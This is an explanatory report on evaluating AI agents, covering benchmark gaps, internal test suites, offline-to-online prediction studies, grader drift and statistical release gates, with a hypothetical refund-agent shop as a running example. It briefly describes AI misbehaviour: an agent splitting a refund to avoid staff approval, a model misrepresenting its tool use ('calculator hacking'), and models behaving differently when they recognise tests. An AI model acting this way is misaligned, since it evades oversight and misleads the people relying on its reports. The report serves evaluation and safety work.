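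Public benchmarks test general versions of some of these skills. A good tau-bench score is a reason to expect that an agent can follow a written returns policy, but the shop still has to check that the agent follows the shop's own policy.

### Risks that popular benchmarks leave out

Public benchmarks can also omit behaviour that matters far beyond one company. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked 194,955 benchmark questions against the risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or carrying out AI research. All of these matter for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Only 191 questions concerned tool use.

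Prandi and colleagues studied six sets of questions and answers. Two of them, the exam questions of MMLU and a test of social bias called BBQ, supplied 89% of the total. The researchers deliberately left out coding and mathematics tests, and the six sets included no agent benchmarks. Later accounts have sometimes overstated the scope of their result. Caban, for example, describes it as covering the entire public benchmark corpus.

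They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the questions, after comparing its labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597. Agreement was good but not perfect, so the model may have missed a few relevant questions. The finding is still strong evidence that readers can learn almost nothing about loss of control from high scores on these six tests, though other tests may cover such behaviour.

A refund agent can evade oversight in small ways. If it can approve refunds of up to $100 on its own, it might split a $180 refund into two payments to avoid asking staff. A high score on exam questions doesn't show whether an agent will do this, so the shop should include tasks in its internal evaluation that give the agent a reason to try.

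### Using public scores to make a shortlist

Public benchmarks can still help in choosing a model. Microsoft recommends them for ruling out clearly weak models, spotting a new version that is much worse than the old one, and getting a rough idea of ability. For example, a model that solves 30% of SWE-bench is probably not ready for production. But Microsoft advises against using a five-point difference to choose between models. It also writes that a score has no information about tasks the benchmark did not test, which is hard to reconcile with its advice on ruling out models. The moderate correlations between many benchmarks suggest that a score does give some information about untested tasks.

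Using public scores to shortlist models can greatly reduce testing. Suppose the example shop has 20 models to choose from and wants to run each one five times on its 300 tasks. Testing all 20 would take 30,000 attempts, while testing a shortlist of four would take 6,000.

The shortlist may leave out a model that would have suited the shop. A company that used the Artificial Analysis index to choose models for Roig's office tasks would probably have dropped Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shop can reduce this risk by setting a low cut-off and giving a few models below it a short trial on its own tasks. Roig similarly recommends that internal tests start with a few attempts for every candidate, with many more for the best two or three.

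### Grading whether the work is acceptable

Some newer benchmarks are meant to measure what maintainers judged in METR's study. One is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as a reason to grade more than test results. The benchmark's first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects, whose maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

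The maintainers divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop them accepting a patch, and less serious points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Besides running ordinary tests, the harness checks whether the agent changed more of the project than necessary. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not detect the fault. For complex tasks, a language model can adapt the benchmark's tests to the function names an agent chose, so that a correct patch does not fail because its names differ from those the tests expect.

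One FrontierCode task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function could send the two parts of the message to different places. Another maintainer might have accepted the patch, because such judgements vary. METR's reviewers, for example, rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. FrontierCode reduces this inconsistency by applying the same written criteria to every agent, but the criteria still reflect particular maintainers' preferences.

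Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks than the previous version, drawn from 55% more projects. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request did not mention. At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 5.5 with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions, the gap between first and last grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, so the new version separates them better. One of them, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth, so even two versions of the same benchmark can lead to different shortlists of models.

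FrontierCode also warrants caution. Cognition sells a product in the field it is measuring. Lu and colleagues kept the first version's tasks private, so outsiders cannot easily audit them. They report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer wrongly accepted patches and in another as fewer grading errors of all kinds. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*. Independent researchers could usefully repeat METR's study with FrontierCode by showing patches that passed to maintainers who did not write the criteria and counting how many they accept.

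The example shop can use the same grading method without using the benchmark. Its support managers could treat a wrong refund amount or a missing identity check as a blocker, and an awkward explanation as a less serious fault. Politeness would then no longer offset a payment to the wrong customer in the agent's grade.

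## Do internal evaluations predict what happens after release?

The decisive check on an internal evaluation is to compare its results with what happens after release. The best evidence comes from an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old one. Both groups use the product at the same time, so a holiday rush or a policy change affects them equally.

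Few organisations have published a check of whether their internal evaluations predict what happens after release. CodeReviewBench compared a fixed test with what developers later did, but mostly across competing products. In 2026, Meta and OpenAI each compared their own predictions with live use, and the results were mixed.

### Meta's 489 comparisons

Meta runs A/B tests on changes to an AI assistant, but each test takes seven days and there are too many candidates to test them all. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied whether an offline test, which involves no live users, could predict the A/B results. They checked predictions against live results for 489 comparisons between a candidate and the version it might replace. The comparisons came from 27 experiments on changes ranging from new models to edits of the assistant's instructions.

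In the offline test, both versions answer the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations. A classifier trained on records of real use scores each answer by how likely the user is to return within six hours. A formula then predicts the change in engagement from the difference in average score and three other facts known before the experiment, including whether the candidate's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

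Li and colleagues describe three links that all have to hold for such a prediction to work:

- **Label to outcome.** The classifier learns to predict a return within six hours, so that label has to represent the outcome Meta cares about, which is engagement over seven days.
- **Scorer to behaviour.** The classifier's scores have to reflect real differences between candidates, including behaviour that never appeared in its training records.
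- **Suite to experiment.** The prompts, the length of the conversations and the way scores are averaged have to preserve the differences that would appear among real users.

A better formula cannot fix a badly chosen label. For example, if the constructed shop trained a grader to predict which customers would not write again, the grader would reward answers that made customers give up. Li and colleagues tested the whole chain but did not separately check the links from label to outcome and from scorer to behaviour.

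### Comparing intervals instead of point estimates

Suppose an offline test predicts that engagement will fall by 0.1%, and a live experiment then estimates that it rose by 0.1%, with an interval from −0.9% to 1.1%. If we compared only the two point estimates, we would count the prediction as wrong, even though the experiment doesn't show whether engagement rose or fell.

Li and colleagues therefore compare 95% intervals. They count a live result as a rise if its whole interval is above zero, a fall if the whole interval is below zero, and unresolved otherwise. They apply the same rule to each offline prediction to call a rise or a fall, or to make no call. Precision is the share of calls that match a clear live result, and recall is the share of clear live results that have a matching call.

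Making no prediction in close cases prevents many errors. On the 286 earliest comparisons, the raw classifier score gave the wrong direction 8 times under this rule and 18 times when a prediction was made for every comparison. But the offline interval reflects only the choice of prompts. It leaves out variation between repeated answers and errors in the formula, so it is too narrow to use as a forecast range.

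### Where the 81.1% comes from

The 286 earliest comparisons include data that Meta used to develop the method. Li and colleagues then froze the method and applied it to 90 comparisons from five new experiments, and later to 113 from eight more. Their main finding comes from those 113 comparisons, 68 of which had a clear live result.

| | Raw classifier score | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 72 | 75 |
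| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Live result unresolved | 17 | 17 |
| Precision | 33.3% | 77.3% |
| Recall | 35.3% | 85.3% |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the 35 comparisons between models of different tiers. In these, the raw score made 32 calls and got the direction wrong in 31, while the full method made 33 calls and got them all right. In the 90 earlier comparisons, using the tier alone corrected the direction of all 22 calls that the raw score had got wrong. So the formula's gain came mostly from the models' tiers, which the product team already knew.

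For the 78 comparisons within a tier, F1 was 66.7% with the full method and 63.0% with the raw score. When Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so the full method may be no better than the raw score here. In the preceding batch, the full method made 12 calls within a tier, and none matched a clear live result. Meta uses the method to choose between training checkpoints and between versions of the assistant's instructions, and most of those choices are within a tier. If the constructed shop changed only its agent's instructions, its comparison would also be within a tier, and 81.1% would be far too optimistic a guide.

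The method still did better than five other offline evaluators in use at Meta. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, its F1 was 72.4%, while theirs were 46.7%, 45.8%, 43.9%, 16.7% and 0%. Li and colleagues had to reconstruct the two highest of those five from screenshots. Evidently, an internal test can be in everyday use without predicting live results well.

The study has other limits. It measures engagement rather than quality or safety, and a user may return within six hours because the assistant's first answer was wrong. Meta computed every prediction before the experiment, but the researchers chose their analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes. The 113 comparisons are not independent, because those within an experiment can share a control group. Giving each of the eight experiments equal weight lowers F1 from 81.1% to 63.0%.

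### Forecasting misbehaviour at OpenAI

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that contained it. After release, the same graders checked real replies to test the forecasts.

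The simulation's forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts.

The researchers also compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a forecast that every rate would stay the same. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. Many rates hardly changed, so the no-change forecast was hard to beat. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight.

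The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test and live environments. If the environments had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A shop that tests an agent by replaying old customer conversations also needs its simulated tools to behave like the live ones. For example, a simulated payment system that never times out would hide any double refunds that timeouts cause.

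### Building a suite from real use

Taking tasks from the product's own records is one way to strengthen the link between suite and experiment. Another team at Meta did this for a coding assistant with an automated process called REAP, which Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *REAP*. It has five main steps:

1. Find code changes that developers merged after exactly one conversation with the assistant.
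2. Remove each change from the current code and leave everything else in place.
3. Discard requests that identify the finished change, that tests cannot check or that came from a template.
4. Use a language model to select tests that exercise the changed code.
5. Run each test three times without the change and keep it if the third run fails. The first two runs are a warm-up, because the build system often fails at first for unrelated reasons.

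The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks. Jha and colleagues checked samples of the language models' decisions by hand. They agreed with 87 of 100 decisions about whether a request was testable and 43 of 50 about whether a test was relevant. Meta has to rebuild the benchmark regularly because its internal tools expire and old changes become impossible to remove cleanly.

Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. The top three were within about one percentage point of each other, which is too close to rank them. Meta also used Harvest to inform a decision about its own set-up. Giving the agent notes written by developers about the codebase raised its success rate by 6.4 percentage points with a basic agent harness, but didn't help with an advanced one.

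Jha and colleagues warn that the filters, which drop ambiguous requests and work that developers abandoned, favour clean, well-specified tasks. Harvest's realistic tasks are a reason to expect its scores to predict live results, but the study reports no comparison that would show whether they do.

Harvest uses only conversations in which the developer sent one request. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed tasks from longer conversations, the kind Harvest excludes. Of these tasks, 87.6% depended on requirements that the developer added, clarified or changed in later messages, and about 14% involved more than one session. Their software combines each task's requirements into a single description. The engineers who had written the original code approved more than 94% of the task boundaries, descriptions and quality criteria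 they checked.

Giving the agent the whole task in a single description makes the task easy to repeat, but the agent then doesn't need to ask questions. The shop should therefore keep some tasks in which the customer reveals the order number or the fault only when asked. Lu, Zeng and colleagues checked their tests by running them on deliberately broken solutions. The shop can check its grader the same way, and fix it if it passes, for example, a refund sent to the wrong card.

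### CursorBench and its missing coefficient

Cursor builds CursorBench, the internal evaluation suite for its coding tool, from its own engineers' sessions. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that software traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which provides both a task and a reference solution. Cursor keeps the task descriptions short and ambiguous, uses agents as graders and refreshes the suite every few months. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one task that consists of an error message and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will question the user.

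Jain writes that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience, as measured in live use, more closely than public benchmark rankings do. He supports this with a chart but gives no correlation coefficient, and he describes the live measures only as signals of interaction and output quality. Readers therefore cannot tell how strong the match is or how much it depends on a few very weak models.

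Cursor is also judging its own test, and it sells a model that the test ranks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (61.6%) and GPT-5.5 (59.2%) at their default settings. Both rivals scored slightly higher than Composer at their highest settings. Outsiders have little means of checking whether the test is biased, though these scores do not show that it is. Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they do not independently confirm Cursor's results.

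Keeping a suite internal does not rule out contamination either. LLM Reference (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, notes that Cursor discloses a training-data advantage for Grok 4.5, one of the listed models.

### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced tau-bench's simulated customers with 451 people on all 165 tasks and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The simulated customers cooperated too readily and gave all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people objected. As a result, agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

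The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled real users. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The simulators also rated the service too generously afterwards, and tau-bench's pass or fail result was only weakly related to people's ratings of the service.

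Chance probably explains part of the mismatch between simulated and real customers that Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) reported in *Lost in Simulation*. They sorted 18 retail tasks by difficulty, using five simulated runs of each. The agent failed every simulated run of the hardest tasks, but it succeeded on them 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, its success rate with people was only 39.0%. Some of the simulated failures on the hardest tasks were probably bad luck, so the agent would tend to do better on a fresh set of runs even with the same simulator.

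Speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English drew from the same 18 tasks, so chance in choosing the tasks does not explain the study's 11-point gap between them. The constructed shop could look for such gaps by having people play the customer in a sample of its tasks, using staff who did not build the agent and preferably some real customers too.

### Graders that stop working

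Graders can be useful predictors. *A/B Agent* (2026), which concerns business strategies rather than AI agents, reports that one of the scores from a language-model grader correlated at 0.742 with the strategies' results in live A/B tests.

But a grader that worked on old agents can fail on new ones. In the earliest experiments, Meta's classifier got the direction right in 57 of 64 comparisons between models of different tiers. In the next batch, which had different candidates, the same classifier got the direction wrong in all 22 cases. All 22 had score gains well above the usual range, and the classifier had also been wrong in most of the earlier cases with gains that high.

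An unusually high score is therefore a reason to read transcripts. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% on CursorBench, Cursor's evaluators suspected that it was cheating and read its work on the hardest tasks. They concluded that it had solved them without cheating. This account comes from a customer story published by Anthropic, which sells the model.

Teams also change their graders. Cursor (2026) added new types of task and revised some of its grading criteria between CursorBench 3.0 and 3.1, so a difference between scores on the two versions may not reflect a difference between the agents. OpenAI recomputed its old GPT-5 results after changing its graders, and the shop should likewise recompute its current agent's results when it changes its own. It should also keep a set of transcripts with human verdicts and rerun the grader on them before each release. Each time,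 it should add some transcripts from the newest candidate, because old ones alone would not have exposed the failure at Meta.

### Tuning to the suite

Repeated adjustment can inflate scores on an internal suite, as it does on a public benchmark. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they selected formulas. Choosing one type of formula with hindsight gave an F1 of 79.2%, compared with 72.8% when each choice used only earlier experiments. They caution that the shortage of early data explains some of the gap.

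They also found that 250 carefully chosen prompts, each continued for three simulated turns, predicted live results slightly better than single answers to all 5,000 prompts (79.8% against 77.6%). But they chose those settings using the same data. In a larger set of experiments, continuing the conversations raised F1 by 6.6 points (range −6.7 to 23.7), so the benefit is uncertain.

The shop could set aside 100 of its 300 refund tasks and run them only when it proposes a version for release. If the success rate is about 85%, the difference in success rate between those 100 tasks and the other 200 has a standard error of 4.4 points. In a single release, a gap of 9 points or more would suggest overfitting. A smaller gap would matter if it grew from one release to the next.

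### Models can recognise a test

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether they came from a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Private evaluations were as easy to recognise as public ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

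Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves, although a model that can recognise one when asked does not necessarily act differently in it. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The monitoring model also flagged this as affecting GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the tests. An internal suite could therefore make an agent look more careful than it will be with customers.

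Tests built from real conversations were much harder to distinguish from real use, and all three of the study's measures of test recognition were within 2.6 times their rate in live traffic. The shop can do the same by using real customer messages with the personal details replaced and avoiding giveaways such as a customer called "Test User 1".

### A forecast log for a small organisation

A small company cannot run 27 live experiments, but it can write down what it expects from each release and check afterwards. Before release, the constructed shop would record:

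- the versions of the agent, suite and grader, and the suite score with its interval;
- one live measure, defined exactly, such as the share of requests in which staff later have to correct a refund;
- the dates over which it will count (OpenAI used the period from 7 to 21 days after release);
- its forecast for that measure;
- the "no change" forecast, which is the current version's rate.

Nobody should edit an entry after release, but the team can add dated corrections. OpenAI's record shows why such corrections are useful. Williams and colleagues had registered one of the old rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, and correcting it made their method look worse. They also improved their simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before seeing the outcomes. They published the results for each stage, so readers can see the effect of the changes.

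A simple forecast is that live errors will fall in proportion to failures on the suite. The current agent fails 16% of the suite and the candidate fails 13%. If staff now correct refunds in 4.0% of requests, the forecast for the candidate is 4.0% × 13/16, or 3.25%. Suppose the shop had made such forecasts for its last four releases, starting from a correction rate of 6.0%.

| Release | Forecast | "No change" forecast | Actual rate |
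|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The forecasts were off by 0.33 points on average, compared with 0.50 for assuming no change. The suite therefore helped somewhat, but only for the two releases with large improvements. All four forecasts were too low, which suggests that gains on the suite shrink in live use. The shop could add the average miss to its new forecast, raising it from 3.25% to about 3.6%. Four releases are too few to be sure of either pattern.

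The suite correctly predicted an improvement every time, but anyone who always expects new versions to be better would have been right just as often. The log would be more informative if it included versions that the suite scored as worse, but the shop will rarely release those. The shop could instead have a rejected version draft replies, which staff would compare with the ones customers received. This carries no risk for customers, but it cannot show how they would have reacted to the drafts.

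Comparing the months before and after a release can also mislead. At OpenAI, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. The shop should run both versions at once, with customers assigned at random, whenever it can. With 5,000 requests for each version, a fall from 4.0% to 3.25% would have a margin of error of 0.73 points, so the experiment would have about a 50% chance of giving a clear result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 9,700 requests per version, or two months of the shop's traffic.

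If the forecasts keep turning out wrong, the three links from Meta's study suggest where to look for the cause. The shop should first ask whether corrected refunds are the right outcome to predict, since staff may miss some mistakes. Next, it should compare the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on recent transcripts. It should rewrite the tasks only after these checks, starting with the kinds of request that went wrong in live use and never appeared in the suite.

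## How should several evaluations be combined into one release decision?

When the hypothetical shop decides whether to release its candidate, it must weigh success on refund tasks, identity checks, clarity, cost, fraud tests and a tau-bench score. Usually some of these results have improved and others have worsened. A release gate is a rule, fixed before testing, for deciding from such results whether to release, hold or reject a version. The same results can pass one gate and fail another.

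### Averaging can hide harm

If the shop releases any version that raises a weighted average of its measures, it can release one that sends more refunds to the wrong customers. Suppose it gives task success a weight of 60%, clear explanations 20%, and sending refunds to the right customer 20%. A new version raises task success from 84% to 87% and clarity from 80% to 90%, but the share of refunds that reach the right customer falls from 100% to 97%. The weighted average still rises from 86.4% to 89.6%, so the shop would release the version. If it paid 10,000 refunds a month, about 300 would go to the wrong person.

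The weights determine how much gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. Here, one extra point of clarity offsets misdirecting 1% of refunds, a trade no manager would accept if asked directly.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which describes a method for specifying and testing company agents, gives a similar invented example. An agent decides which product reviews to publish, and a developer edits its instructions so that it passes fewer angry reviews to staff. The reported overall pass rate on 200 cases rises from 91.0% to 93.5% (though the group results add up to 95.5%). But the agent now publishes 3 of the 20 reviews that contain personal data, such as an email address. The author reports often seeing this pattern in practice.

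Averaging settles conflicts between measures by combining them into a single number. This works well for qualities that can reasonably make up for each other, such as tone and brevity, but badly when one of them measures a serious harm.

### Requiring every test to pass can block good versions

The opposite rule is to release a version only if it passes every test. This would stop the version that misdirects refunds, however much it improved elsewhere. But even a harmless version can fail a test by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten.

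The release decision also depends on what counts as passing. If every test requires significant evidence of improvement, a version that only equals the old one on some measure has about a 5% chance of passing that test, so the shop would release almost nothing. If every test requires only that there be no significant drop, small and noisy tests become the easiest to pass. A workable release rule therefore needs different requirements for different measures.

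### Spotify's rule

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes such a gate at the music-streaming company Spotify. Success metrics, such as minutes of music played, are those the change should improve. Guardrail metrics, such as minutes of podcasts played, need not improve but must not get materially worse. Spotify also watches for deterioration in other measures, such as crashes, and checks the experiment itself, for example by confirming that users were split between the versions as planned.

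Spotify releases a change only if:

1. at least one success metric is significantly better;
2. the test shows that every guardrail metric is no worse than a margin set in advance;
3. no metric shows a significant deterioration;
4. no quality check shows that the experiment was faulty.

A drop in a guardrail metric can meet the second condition and still fail the third. For example, a large experiment can show that the metric fell by one point when the margin is two.

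Many companies instead combine their metrics into one weighted criterion. Schultzberg and colleagues object that developing a good criterion takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that experimenters can find its results hard to interpret. Separate metrics avoid these problems, although somebody still has to choose the margins.

Spotify wrote its rule for live experiments, but a team can apply the same logic to a test suite. The shop in the example could use success on refund tasks as its success metric. Its guardrails could include identity checks, clear explanations, cost and the success rate on each main type of request.

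### Showing that nothing got materially worse

The test for guardrail metrics comes from medicine. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a small amount specified in advance, called the non-inferiority margin. The name is therefore misleading if taken literally, as the European Medicines Agency warned in its guideline on choosing margins (EMA, 2005). EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* is intended to replace the 2005 document.

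Let d be the observed change in an agent's pass rate, s the standard error of d, and m the margin, which is the largest acceptable drop. The new version passes if d − 1.645s is above −m, so even a pessimistic estimate of the drop must be smaller than m. With the factor 1.645, a version whose true pass rate has fallen by m passes about 5% of the time.

Teams often use a weaker rule and release a version unless they detect significant harm. Under this rule, a version passes if d + 1.645s is above −m. Because the rule adds 1.645s where the stricter one subtracts it, more noise makes the test easier to pass.

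*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two rules for a hypothetical new version that is truly 20 points worse, with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10 points. The weaker rule releases the version 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it 0.08% of the time.

They also simulated a version tested on 32 groups of tasks, called slices, with 512 examples in each. The version was better on 31 slices and worse on one, by 0.2 points more than the allowed margin. The "no detected harm" rule released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test. The "no detected harm" rule did worse with 32 slices than with one because it used a standard correction for multiple tests, which makes harm harder to detect. The excess harm in this simulation was small, but the first calculation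 shows that the rule can let through large harms too.

### Why guardrails need more data but no stricter threshold

Under Spotify's rule, a change can qualify through any of its success metrics, so each added metric gives it another chance to qualify by luck. With three independent metrics tested at the 5% level, a change that improves nothing has a 14% chance of appearing to improve at least one. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of success metrics, which makes each test stricter.

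Guardrails don't need this correction, because a version must pass all of them to be released. Suppose a version is worse by more than the margin on one of ten guardrails. It has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and the other nine tests cannot raise its chance of release, so the chance of a false approval is at most 5%.

False rejections do accumulate, because a harmless version must pass all ten tests. A test's power is the probability that it passes a version it should pass. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a summary of the paper, says that ten independent guardrails with 80% power each let a harmless version through only about 11% of the time. With 90% power each, the figure is 35%, and with 99% it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

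Schultzberg and colleagues keep the whole decision at power 1 − β by giving each test a power of 1 − β/(G + 1), where G is the number of guardrails and the added 1 accounts for the success requirement. With ten guardrails and a target of 90%, each test needs a power of 99.1%. This works however the metrics are correlated, but if they tend to rise and fall together, fewer harmless versions fail and the correction is larger than necessary. Spotify's alarms for deterioration and faulty experiments need a further adjustment, which is negligible if their combined false-alarm rate is about 1%.

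The extra power requires more tests. If two versions have the same true pass rate p and each attempts its own separate sample of tasks, the number of tasks needed per version is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + z)² / m²

where z is 1.282 for 90% power and 2.326 for 99%. For a pass rate of 90% and a margin of 3 points, n is about 1,700 at 90% power and about 3,150 at 99%. The constructed shop has 300 tasks.

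A team can narrow the gap in a few ways. It can use fewer guardrails, for example by merging two measures of the same quality. Where little is at stake, it can accept a wider margin: 5 points instead of 3 reduces the required sample from 3,150 to about 1,140. The easiest improvement is to give both versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task.

### Deciding on the refund candidate

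In the constructed example, the current version passed 252 of the 300 tasks and the candidate passed 261. The shop compares the two sets of results.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current version passes** | 240 | 12 |
| **Current version fails** | 21 | 27 |

Only the 33 tasks on which the two versions' results differ help determine which is better. The candidate newly passes 21 and newly fails 12, a net gain of nine tasks out of 300, or 3 percentage points. If a candidate newly passes b of n tasks and newly fails c, the standard error of the gain is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here that is √32.73/300, or 1.9 points.

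The pessimistic estimate is 3 − 1.645 × 1.9, or about −0.1 points. This is just below zero, so the shop has not shown that the candidate is better. But it is well above −2, so the candidate is not inferior at a 2-point margin. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, also does not show that the candidate is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split 33 changed results at least as unevenly as 21 to 12 about one time in six.

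Under Spotify's rule, the shop should therefore hold the candidate unless it is significantly better on another success metric chosen beforehand. A different rule may suit a version built to save money. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares automated decision methods, counts a method as more efficient if its results are non-inferior and it uses significantly less of some resource. If the candidate had been built to cost less and did, the same 300 results would support releasing it.

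If the shop had ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been 2.9 points, and the shop would have needed more than twice as many tasks to match the precision of the paired comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar difference across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, where the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. If pairing helped the shop's guardrails as much, the number of tasks required would fall from 3,150 to about 1,470.

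Small gaps are hard to confirm even with pairing. Eleven of those 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect the gap they showed with the usual 80% power. If the shop expects another version to have a true gain of 3 points and a similar number of changed results, it needs about 750 tasks for an 80% chance of showing an improvement. Kotawala also warns about power calculators for unpaired samples. With three of five common formulas and tools, applying a simple correction for pairing gives only half the number of tasks needed.

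Repeating each task can also help, because it averages out the variation between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing and averaging together can detect differences several times smaller than either result on its own would suggest. But *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, points out that treating repeated attempts as independent tasks gives a standard error that is too small. If the shop runs five attempts at each of 300 tasks, it should first average the attempts at each task, then compare the 300 averages.

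The overall gain can also hide a loss on one type of request, and ruling this out takes many tasks of each type. Suppose the shop has six types of request with 50 tasks each, and the versions differ on 11% of the tasks in each group, as they do overall. The standard error for one group is about 4.7 points. The candidate would have to score almost 6 points higher on those 50 tasks to show that it was not 2 points worse.

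Zhang, Wu and Qian had this problem with a small model that recognises handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a margin of 3 points. The gate rejected every proposed update, including those in a second experiment where further training raised average accuracy. With this little evidence, they recommend keeping the current version unchanged. The shop could instead use its two or three riskiest types of request as guardrails and write more tasks for those.

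### Rare harms need a separate rule

Suppose the refund agent sends no money to the wrong customer in 300 independent trials. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.99%. If the error rate is ε, the chance of no errors in N trials is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% with N = 300 and solving for ε gives this limit.

The rule of three gives a quick approximation of the highest plausible failure rate after N clean trials, which is 3/N. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let an agent act without approval, applies the exact calculation to short trial periods. After ten clean trials, a failure rate of up to 25.9% is still plausible.

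The shop then has to consider how many requests it handles. At 10,000 requests a month, an error rate of 1% would mean about 100 misdirected refunds a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about one a month, the shop would need roughly 30,000 trials without an error. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies volume by failure rate, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in expected failures. These estimates depend on what the team counts as a failure, so the shop should define this before testing.

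These bounds assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* also points out that if staff reviewed every refund during the trial and stopped the bad ones, a clean record is partly evidence about the staff. The shop should count every wrong refund the agent proposed, including those that staff caught.

A team can get much more evidence from tests designed to provoke the harm. Suppose 1% of the shop's requests are attempts at fraud, and the agent misdirects no refunds in 300 independent fraud tasks. The agent then misdirects refunds in at most about 1% of fraud attempts, or 0.01% of all requests, which is about one a month. This estimate holds only if the test frauds are as varied and skilful as real ones.

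*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result on a 520-prompt public safety benchmark should shift the odds between two possible harm rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds of the higher rate fall to about one fourteenth of their previous value. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall only to 77% of their previous value. A clean result is therefore good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Kaur concludes that no passive benchmark of a practical size would be large enough for very rare harms.

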